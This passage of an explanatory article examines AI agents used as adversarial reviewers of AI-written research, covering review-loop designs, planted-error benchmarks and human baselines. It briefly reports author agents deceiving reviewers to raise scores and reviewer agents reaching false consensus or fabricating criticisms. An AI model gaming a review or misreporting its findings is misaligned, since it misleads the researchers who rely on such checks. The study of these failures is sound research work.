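# AI agents as adversarial reviewers of AI-written research: what the check catches and how it degrades

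## What is adversarial review by AI agents, and what is it meant to replace?

Adversarial review is a way of checking a research paper with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through many steps unaided. One or more agents are told to find what is wrong with a draft. They do not help write the paper, and their job is not to approve it. Another agent then revises the draft to address their criticisms, and the cycle often repeats. The method developed alongside systems that write whole papers with little human help, because those systems produce drafts much faster than people can read them.

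Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe one such arrangement in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave off-the-shelf coding agents a field of optimization theory or physical science and a collection of papers, but no scientific ideas. They then used a prompt that set the procedure for turning the agents' notes into a paper. One subagent (an agent that another agent starts) wrote a stage of the paper, such as a section, and five fresh subagents reviewed it independently. The coordinating agent decided which criticisms were valid and which were major, and another subagent fixed all the valid ones, including the minor ones. If any were major, five reviewers read the corrected text, and the cycle repeated until a review found no major issues. The complete manuscript then went through the same process.

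The history of one draft illustrates what agent criticism can do. Agents had built software that computes lower bounds for a class of hard optimization problems, and they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Each certificate is a file of evidence that a separate program can check. A later audit by agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have refused. The agents repaired the program, rechecked every record and withdrew the claim. Only 188 of the old bounds passed, and after a new run the draft reports 203. The rejected bounds had invalid justifications, but none was found to be false. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, agents found every error known so far in this body of work before any person had looked at it. But no person independently reviewed the same material, so the number of errors the agents missed is unknown.

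A loop of this kind can also run for days without producing an acceptable paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six days and the research question of an unpublished machine-learning paper. The agent took its draft through ten rounds of review and revision, and every round ended in a "Weak Reject". It responded to criticisms of the study's basic soundness by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. An author of the original paper graded the result as a conference referee would and gave it the lowest possible score.

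### The terms, and a worked example

The *author agent* writes and revises the paper. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's setup, a coordinator and its subagents share that role. A *reviewer agent* reads a draft and returns criticisms, a score or both. The *review loop* is the repeated exchange between them, which builders set up in quite different ways.

Suppose a draft contains ten errors and a reviewer agent reports eight, of which four are real. Its *recall*, the share of the errors present that it finds, is four out of ten, or 40%. Its *precision*, the share of its reported errors that are real, is four out of eight, or 50%. The other four reports are *false alarms*. Recall is easy to raise if precision is allowed to fall. If the same agent reported forty errors, it might find eight of the ten. Its recall would double to 80%, but its precision would drop to 20%, and the author agent would have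 32 false alarms to sort out or, worse, to act on. Telling a reviewer to find fault can raise its recall and lower its precision in this way.

Precision can be estimated on any paper by checking each reported error. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires a complete list of the errors in the draft, which nobody has for a real paper. Researchers therefore insert known mistakes, called *planted errors*, into a paper and count how many the reviewers find.

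### Finding errors, judging merit, giving advice

A human referee's report usually points out errors, judges whether the paper deserves acceptance, and advises on revision. These are separate jobs, since a paper without errors can be of no interest to anyone, and an important paper can contain a wrong table that takes an afternoon to fix. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records. They argue that a system that gives helpful feedback may still miss a fatal flaw, and that one that agrees with existing reviews may still make unreliable publication decisions.

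Finding errors, judging merit and giving advice each need a different test. Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer finds errors. To test judgments of merit, researchers usually compare the AI's verdicts with those of a conference committee. Advice should be tested by whether it improves the paper, but it is much easier to ask the recipients whether it helped, and their satisfaction is weak evidence that a reviewer finds errors. In one study that Wang and colleagues summarise, 57.4% of 308 researchers rated feedback from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, as helpful or very helpful, although the system struggled with deeper criticism of methods.

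The reviewer agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study raised many of the faults that human experts later raised and reached the same verdict, but their advice did not save the paper from rejection. The matching verdict is weak evidence that the agents can judge papers, because both papers in the study were clear rejections. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched the experts just as well.

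Conferences have so far been careful to separate finding faults from judging merit. AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a large AI conference, attached an AI review with no score or recommendation to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Automated research systems tend to combine the two tasks. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a Google pipeline that writes machine-learning papers, a single reviewer agent returns strengths, weaknesses, questions and a score from 1 to 10. If the score falls below a threshold such as 8, the system plans extra experiments to answer the criticisms. Under that rule, the system ignores a real error that the reviewer has listed if the draft scores well overall.

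### Why anyone wants the check

In a few weeks, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced material for 45 potential papers, 22 of them already full drafts, and for 8 experimental programmes. The subscriptions cost 800 US dollars a month, but at pay-per-use prices the first four weeks would have cost more than 15,000 dollars. If a person needs three working days to check each of the 53 papers and programmes, checking them all would take about 160 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work. The three-day figure is an assumption, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think it is short for a careful check. They note the same imbalance between production and checking in ScientistTwo, whose builders generated 86 papers and had human reviewers read 33.

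Conferences were short of expert reading time before AI-written papers arrived. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The field had been growing for years before AI could write a paper, so AI cannot account for the whole rise, but its share is no longer small. In the 2026 track for position papers, NeurIPS found that a commercial detector gave 273 of 969 submissions its top score, meaning it flagged AI-generated text in every passage. This suggests heavy use of AI, but it doesn't show that the papers had no human author.

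Adversarial review by AI agents primarily replaces the author's own check. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that scholarly publishing assumes the author has checked the work and takes responsibility for it, and that referees then check it again. When one person can produce more papers than they can read, the author's check is missing, and reviewer agents fill the gap. Some conferences have also used agents as referees. AAAI-26 added AI reviews to the human ones. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, used AI agents as both its main reviewers and its main authors, under human oversight.

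### How well human reviewers do the same jobs

Judging an AI reviewer requires comparing it with human reviewers, who catch fewer errors than most readers expect. The best-known figures come from a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomized 607 of the journal's reviewers to two kinds of training or to none, and sent each of them the same three papers in turn. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two, a recall of 29 to 33%.

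They most often caught biased randomization, meaning that the assignment of patients to treatments was not properly random. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, against fewer than 40% of those who did not, so finding errors and judging merit are at least connected in people. Training helped only a little, according to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 systematic review. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, though the review rates this evidence as low certainty. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite two other trials with similar results. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight weaknesses, and in the other, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors.

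AI reviewers therefore have to find more than about three errors in ten to beat a human reviewer. That figure is for one person reviewing a medical paper alone, whereas journals and conferences normally use several reviewers. The trial measured the quality of the reviews and the errors that reviewers found, so it provides no human baseline for false alarms.

The baseline for judging merit comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014, the programme chairs had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) later reanalysed the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees which papers another committee was also reviewing.

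| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two independent committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. (Cortes and Lawrence's text gives 25.0% for 2014, but 43 of 166 is 25.9%.) About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a rerun. Both can be true because both committees rejected most papers. In 2021 the committees made 401 acceptances in total. Of these, 198 went to the 99 papers that both committees accepted, and the remaining 203 (50.6%) went to papers that the other committee rejected.

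Two committees that each accept a share *p* of the papers at random will disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. Real committees do better than that, though by less than one would hope. Some of their disagreement is harmless, and the rate fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline decisions as agreement. However, the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, which inflates the agreement. Without those papers, the original rate rises to 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated review noise from the records of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper produced the same disagreement rate as in 2021.

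To find the source of the noise, Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into a part shared by all of the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general leniency, and a part for the reviewer's private opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the private part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was individual opinion. Across 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between score and later citations, though they did find one among rejected papers. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

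The first AI reviewers inside automated research systems judged merit, and their builders compared them with these human figures. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, ran an automated reviewer on its own papers to decide which results to keep. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66% on 2025 conference papers, the same as the paper's human figure from NeurIPS 2021. However, the reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with a human rate of 17%.

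*APRES* (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with language models, comparing the decisions of different models and of the same model on two runs, and found that they can disagree significantly less than the human committees did. But Cortes and Lawrence pointed out, before such systems existed, that consistent decisions can still be wrong. For example, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly. Two runs of one model share the same training and may well share the same blind spots, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

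## How is a review loop built?

Review loops differ in their details, but most fit the same six steps. Yang, Li and Li (2026), in *ARIS*, describe a typical one from an open-source system that automates machine-learning research. With a merging step for designs that use several reviewers, the loop runs as follows:

1. The author agent writes a draft.
2. One or more reviewer agents read it independently and return criticisms, usually with a score.
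3. If there are several reviewers, a coordinating agent merges their criticisms and decides which are valid.
4. The author agent responds to each criticism by accepting it, rejecting it with a reason, or recording it as unresolved.
5. The author agent revises the draft and, if a criticism calls for new evidence, runs more experiments.
6. A stopping rule either ends the loop or sends the revised draft back to step 2.

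Small details in these steps can decide whether the review is useful. In step 2, Yang and colleagues let the author agent give the reviewer only file locations and a goal for the review. If it also supplied a summary, the reviewer would judge the summary instead of the work. In step 3, a majority vote would discard a real error that only one of three reviewers had found. MARS, a 2025 design with three reviewers, therefore adds a meta-reviewer to combine their reports. In their implementation of MARS for *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) told the meta-reviewer to weigh the evidence for each position and warned it that a reviewer can be confidently wrong. In step 4, an author agent can avoid addressing hard criticisms by calling them unresolvable, so Yang and colleagues require it to try at least two different remedies first.

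### Who reviews

Yang and colleagues recommend a reviewer from a different model family than the author agent, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models for a draft by Anthropic's Claude, because related models may share blind spots. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. In the one overnight run they documented, the score from the loop's own reviewer rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. They say this does not show that cross-family review is better.

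Using one model to both write and review is simpler, avoids sending confidential code to a second company, and can work. Qiu and Gill tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role on programming problems. Asking the agent to criticise its own code did not raise its success rate, and neither did adding a separate reviewer running the same model. The success rate did rise when they added another agent to challenge the reviewer. The way the agents interacted therefore mattered even though they all ran the same model, but a different reviewer model might have helped more.

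Designers face a similar choice between one general reviewer and several specialists. A general reviewer can notice that a weakness in the method undermines a claim in the abstract. Specialists have narrower jobs, so they are less likely to skip a check. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. A "historian" writes an account of how the field developed, and a "baseline scout" looks for competing methods that should have been included in the paper's comparisons. Other agents ask and answer questions about novelty and technical soundness, and a final agent writes the review. Each review costs about 1.20 US dollars and takes around ten minutes.

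A language-model judge preferred ScholarPeer's reviews to a single agent's in 70% of comparisons, although both used the same model and could search the web. On technical accuracy, ScholarPeer won 37.2% of the comparisons and lost 36.0%. Its advantage was much larger on how constructive the reviews were and how well they assessed a paper's significance. Specialist agents may therefore be more useful for judging merit and giving advice than for finding errors, but this comparison can't confirm that because the judge rated the reviews and did not count the errors they found.

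### What the reviewer remembers and sees

A reviewer that remembers earlier rounds can check whether the author agent fixed the faults it was told about and whether an inconvenient result has disappeared. But it may also stick to its earlier judgments or give credit for effort. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving its reviewer no memory, while the author agent keeps its full history. However, a fresh reviewer can contradict the last one, and the author agent may undo in one round what it did in the round before. Yang and colleagues support reviewers with and without memory, and use a fresh one for the final check of a paper's numbers against the raw results.

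They also offer three levels of access. The reviewer can read only the manuscript, the manuscript and supporting files such as results, or all the code and outputs. Reading only the manuscript takes little work and puts the agent in roughly the position of a journal referee. However, the agent is then unlikely to catch a fault in the code, such as the lax checking program in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project. Full access lets the agent see such faults, but the agent has far more to read, and private code may leave the organization.

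A literature search can catch faults that comparing a paper with its own code would miss, such as repeating someone else's result or omitting the strongest competing method. ScholarPeer restricts its search to work available when the paper was submitted, so that it doesn't penalize the paper for omitting later research.

### When to stop

A loop can stop when the draft reaches a certain score, after a fixed number of rounds, or when reviewers find no new faults. A score is easy to track, but it gives the author agent something to aim for other than a correct paper. Yang and colleagues write that author agents will use various methods to deceive reviewers and raise the score quickly. Their loop stops when the score exceeds 6 out of 10 and the author agent has resolved every critical issue, or after four rounds if the draft never meets both conditions. Requiring critical issues to be resolved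 avoids a problem with ScientistTwo's rule, under which a draft with a listed error can pass if its overall score is good.

A fixed number of rounds suits an experiment because it makes the cost predictable and papers easier to compare. However, the number doesn't depend on the state of the draft, so a poor draft may need more rounds than it gets, and a good one is edited anyway. Yang and colleagues warn that too many rounds can make a paper worse. One safeguard is to discard bad revisions. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), a system of 30 specialist agents, keeps a revision only if it passes every check and its review score does not fall.

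Stopping when reviewers find no new faults best fits the purpose of adversarial review, but agents told to find fault usually find something. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of reporting a major error in a draft that has none. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five approve the draft is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An error-free draft would then need about three rounds on average, and the author agent might introduce real errors while fixing imaginary ones. A loop with this rule therefore needs a cap on rounds and a coordinator that can dismiss false alarms.

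### Project APE

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) applies staged review to economics papers on the effects of government policies. David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, finds a question, downloads public data, writes the analysis code and drafts the paper. If the data are unavailable, it is supposed to switch to another question rather than invent data. The process is almost fully automatic, though in February 2026 Yanagizawa-Drott said each paper still needed some initial human input. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), the set-up questions covered the policy area, the method and whether to include reviews by outside models.

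Eleven models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts, audit code and judge the results. A summary of the lab's methodology page, *Project APE*, lists six stages of review:

1. Several "advisor" checks run independently and in parallel.
2. A theory review checks papers that contain a formal economic model.
3. An exhibit review gives visual feedback on the figures and tables.
4. A prose review covers the writing.
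5. Simulated referees write journal-style reports.
6. Claude Code revises the paper.

The project also scans the code for fabricated data and runs a replication test, which checks that the code runs and produces the reported results. A paper that fails receives "virtual losses", which count against it in the tournament as if it had lost matches. Good writing is less likely to get a paper past these checks than past a reviewer. But code that reproduces the reported results can still implement a bad analysis.

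In the tournament, AI-written papers compete with articles from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A language model compares two papers at a time without being told which is AI-written. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because models can favour whichever paper comes first. The current judge is Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The project chose a model from outside Anthropic so that the judge would not favour writing from its own model family. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that the judge compares papers on novelty, policy relevance, scope, execution and identification strategy, the method for separating a policy's effect from everything else that changed.

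According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), the judge is told to reward openness about limitations and credible methods, even when the study finds no effect. It is also told to penalise failed placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, and analyses without proper robustness checks.

The results feed into TrueSkill, a rating system that gives each paper an estimated quality *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*. The ranking uses *μ* − 3*σ*, so a paper cannot reach the top through a few lucky wins. For example, a paper with *μ* = 30 and *σ* = 5 scores 15 and ranks below a paper with *μ* = 26 and *σ* = 2, which scores 20.

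Published human papers are still well ahead of AI-written ones. In February 2026, AI papers won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. By April, according to Li, human papers were winning 82.9% of these matches, which suggests that the gap had narrowed. But the February judge was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which may explain some of the change. In mid-April, Zampa found an average TrueSkill score of 12.3 for 981 AI papers and 27.8 for 41 human ones.

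Hiding the authors' names may not make the comparison blind. Li found that 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares how outcomes changed for people affected by a policy and for people who were not. A judge could learn to associate it with AI, or tire of it. Li suggests the method is more common in the AI papers because the system finds questions by searching for policy changes that suit it.

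If so, the problem arises before any reviewer reads a draft, and better reviews will do little to fix it. *HLER* (2026), which presents a rival system that keeps people involved, also points to invented hypotheses and limited feasibility checks at the same early stage. Project APE itself doesn't treat its reviews as a substitute for human ones. Its disclaimer, quoted in a catalogue of research systems (*Project APE*, 2026), says that none of the papers have been peer-reviewed and that nobody should base policy on them.

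### A reviewer and a critic

Project APE adds reviewers to catch more kinds of faults. Qiu and Gill instead use one reviewer and add a critic to check the reviewer's work. They designed and tested their protocol for code, but its structure could also be used for papers.

A main agent writes the code or a plan for it. The reviewer examines this version, and the critic checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If they disagree, the reviewer answers and the critic responds again, for at most five rounds. No agent may edit the code during this exchange, so the main agent can't rewrite it while the other two are still debating its faults. Once they agree on a review, the main agent makes its changes and the process starts again on the new version. The loop ends only if the reviewer finds no faults on its first pass and the critic agrees immediately. In the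 largest test, Qiu and Gill also limited the main agent to two cycles on the plan and two on the code.

They compared the protocol with simpler designs on three sets of tasks. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real faults in open-source software. Both use hidden tests to check whether the code works. SWE-PRBench tests the review alone by comparing an agent's comments on 100 proposed code changes with comments from human reviewers. Its measure, F1, combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

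| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench (105 problems) | Hard problems solved (of 57) | SWE-PRBench (F1) | SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | 71.6% |
| Self-criticism | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 | 0.495 | – |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 | 0.457 | 75.2% |
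| Reviewer and critic, with evidence rule | 3 | – | – | 0.533 | – |

The reviewer and critic produced the best code but, at first, the worst reviews. In individual cases, Qiu and Gill found what they call *false consensus*, in which the agents agreed without enough evidence. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic correctly objected that it contained a bug. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. In another, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative one, and the benchmark's judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. Qiu and Gill argue that agents asked to produce a joint answer tend to agree whether or not they have found the truth. Such agreement is especially misleading in a review because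 it looks like independent confirmation.

To fix this, they changed the instructions so that the critic must agree, disagree while citing code that contradicts the reviewer, or raise a concern that it cannot yet support. If it raises such a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the fault. A confident tone is no longer enough to win the argument. With this change, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the five results.

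This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly small. Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on SWE-PRBench and then measured the improvement on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on new material. They did not use the rule in the other two tests. The benchmark also counts a valid comment as wrong if no human reviewer made it. The rule still lets the critic agree without citing anything, which is how the tentative concerns got through.

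The gains in code quality are modest too. On LiveCodeBench, the protocol solved about five more problems than MARS. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 18 more of the 500 issues than an agent working without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). The protocol also caused some failures. In one, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately. The critic didn't dismiss the question as irrelevant, so the main agent added code that nobody had asked for, and the result failed the hidden tests.

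The evidence rule would be harder to apply to papers than to code. A reviewer can quote a sentence that contradicts a table, but many serious faults in papers are omissions, such as a missing control group or an untested alternative explanation, which a reviewer can't quote. For those faults, the loop's builder would need to accept other evidence, such as the claim that depends on the missing test.

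## How many planted errors do AI reviewers find, and does pooling several reviewers help?

A review loop can only fix the errors its reviewers find. Tests with planted errors measure how many they find. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether a criticism refers to the planted error or only to something near it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, applied this method to ten open-access psychology papers. Litvak listed 62 types of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and planted ten errors in each paper by altering sentences or deleting material. For example, Litvak deleted a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required, and a sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome. General-purpose models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, then reviewed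 the papers.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about 50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 0.32 |
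| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. Litvak warns against inferring much from differences of a few errors. He ran the systems between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

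Most of these systems found a much larger share of errors than the human reviewers in the *BMJ* trial, who caught 29 to 33% of major errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports another experiment, in which only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified an inserted flaw. But no people reviewed Litvak's papers, and the errors in the three tests may differ greatly in difficulty.

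All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, yet no system pointed out that it was missing. An omission leaves no wrong sentence to object to, so a reviewer can notice it only by knowing what a complete paper should contain. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test where models struggled to identify deleted passages even when they had the original document.

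The test did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors, but these numbers don't give its precision, because the original papers had faults of their own and nobody checked the other comments.

### Results in other fields

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and pure mathematics. They ran the most expensive models on 24 of the papers. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71.6%, when it ran in OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. The same model found 59.8% when it reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt.

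OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design or interpretation and 83.3% of the false claims, but only 47.3% of the altered symbols and numbers in equations. A wrong sign is a more clear-cut mistake than a bad interpretation, but an altered symbol is a tiny change, and a running summary doesn't help much with an error inside a single equation.

Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the planted errors, close to its result in Litvak's test. This low score may reflect the test as much as the tool, because Reviewer3 returns a short list of its most important criticisms and the papers in Nguyen and colleagues' test contained a median of 46 planted errors each. A reviewer that makes ten comments will score badly on such a paper even if all ten are correct.

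Recall also varied widely by model in OpenAIReview, from 33.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 71.6% with GPT-5.5. Low recall can be hard to notice if the reviewer is severe. If a reviewer asked for major revision of nearly every paper but missed half of the planted errors, its negative verdict on a paper would be little evidence that it had found the errors.

### What the reviewer is told to do

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both recall and false alarms. They made four copies of each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They left one copy clean and planted up to four errors in each of the other three, for a total of 357. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. A panel of models then judged whether the criticisms of the clean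 copies were false.

They also varied the instructions. The shortest prompt asked only for a referee report. A 471-word prompt listed four kinds of error to look for, and a 5,946-word prompt explained in detail how to look for them. The results for the astrophysics papers are below. Brackets show the share of criticisms of the clean copies that were false alarms.

| Model | One-sentence prompt | 471-word prompt | 5,946-word prompt |
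|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |

This is good evidence that telling a reviewer to hunt for errors raises its recall and lowers its precision. The 471-word prompt increased both the number of errors found and the share of false alarms for all three models. With the longest prompt, Claude kept its full gain in errors found, Gemini gained more, and GPT-5.5 lost nearly all of its gain. The share of false alarms fell for all three, so detailed instructions can restore some of the lost precision. They did not on the machine-learning papers, where the share of false alarms was between 11 and 23% with either of the longer prompts.

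The real share of false alarms is probably higher than these figures suggest, because Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clearly false criticisms, not vague ones or those open to interpretation. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the strongest systems, the panel judged 30% of these criticisms false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general criticisms in each field.

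Errors about cited work were the hardest to find. In the main comparison on astrophysics papers, no ordinary reviewer found more than 26.7% of them. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, is required to open the cited papers and found 46.7%. Claude Code was also allowed to fetch the papers but never did, so permission alone did not help. On machine-learning papers, Skepthical lost its advantage, apparently because the models' existing knowledge covered more of the literature.

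Training a model on human reviews doesn't guarantee that it can find errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found fewer than 2% of the planted errors in either field. Its size may partly explain this, but a model can also learn to write convincing reviews without learning to check a paper.

### Contradictions at different depths

A contradiction in a paper's main claim matters more than one in a minor setting. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a test around this difference in *Beyond Imitation*. For each of 257 AI conference papers, a language model graphed how the claims, evidence and methods depended on one another. Another model then rewrote one passage at a time to contradict the original, producing 1,164 altered versions with a single contradiction each. The researchers measured each contradiction's severity by the distance in the graph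 between the altered passage and a main claim.

One paper originally said that an image model could defend itself against attacks by using its own encoder. An altered version says that the encoder is not enough. Another version has changes further from the main claim, in several experimental settings, including a threshold changed from 0.2 to 0.5.

Teo and colleagues built a reviewer that reads the paper three times before writing a review. It found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best existing system they tested. This is a pooled result, because they counted a contradiction as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. Their reviewer used Claude Sonnet 4, while the existing systems used OpenAI models. When they put Claude into one of those systems, its recall rose considerably but stayed below their reviewer's, so both the model and the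 reading procedure helped.

Recall generally fell as the contradictions moved further from the main claims. This is reassuring if it happens because reviewers are concentrating on what matters. But some of the fall may be unavoidable. If a paper mentions a threshold only once, changing it from 0.2 to 0.5 may not contradict anything a reviewer can see.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

The method's biggest weakness is that planted errors may differ from the mistakes authors make. The researcher also partly decides how hard the errors are to find. The models found nearly everything in Litvak's first set, so Litvak wrote harder errors. The best model's score of 71% therefore depends on how hard Litvak made them as well as on the model. Researchers can also misjudge difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues classed typos as "subtle" and inconsistencies between methods and results as "clear",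 but reviewers found the typos more often.

Planted errors also tend to contradict the rest of the paper, because the author wrote the surrounding text to fit the correct version. An author who misunderstands a statistical test will probably make the same mistake in the methods, the results and the conclusion, leaving no inconsistency to spot. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure strengthens this bias by keeping an error only if other text contradicts it or the altered passage is obviously flawed on its own.

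Language models write most of these errors, and they may write the kind that language models notice, a concern Nguyen and colleagues also raise. They checked 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not to be errors. Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 contradictions. The raters thought 34% did not flow from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer could notice that a sentence doesn't fit the text around it without understanding the error.

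Teo and colleagues also tested their reviewer on papers that authors had withdrawn because of errors. It raised a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal notice for 26.1% of the papers, and exactly the same problem for 16.1%. Both figures are far below its 70% recall on planted contradictions in main claims. The results aren't directly comparable, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics and some notices were vague. Still, recall on planted errors probably overestimates recall on real ones, especially errors that an author has carried consistently through a paper.

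Errors by the judges that count the detections are a smaller concern. A human annotator agreed with the judging panel on 127 of 132 decisions for one of Zubeldia and colleagues' papers, and the panel was too generous in the other five. Teo and colleagues' judge was too strict, recognising only 86.8% of the contradictions their reviewer had correctly found. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gaps between the best and worst reviewers.

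### Finding an error without acting on it

A reviewer can mention a planted error without treating it as important. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), three Claude models of different sizes reviewed 60 papers in which researchers had planted wrong numbers. The reviewers often quoted the wrong numbers but hardly lowered their scores. Two reviews of the same unchanged paper normally differed by 3.8 to 4.8 points on a 100-point scale. The average drop caused by the errors was smaller than this variation for the two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, and only about one point larger for Opus, the largest.

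The researchers then removed the experiments and all the tables. Opus lowered its score by about six points and Sonnet by about 2.5, while Haiku did not lower its score. A loop that keeps a revision only when the score rises could therefore accept a paper with no evidence in it. Similarly, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* that flaws in research logic had no significant effect on automatic systems' reviews.

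These results don't contradict Litvak's, because recall counts an error as found if the reviewer mentions it anywhere in the review. They suggest that an author agent should receive the individual criticisms, and that a loop should not rely on the score to reflect them.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Pooling counts an error as found if any reviewer reports it. Suppose one reviewer finds 71% of the planted errors and another finds 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.29 × 0.70 = 0.203 of the errors, so together they find about 80%. Adding the weaker reviewer raises recall by nearly nine percentage points.

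The same calculation for all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking gives:

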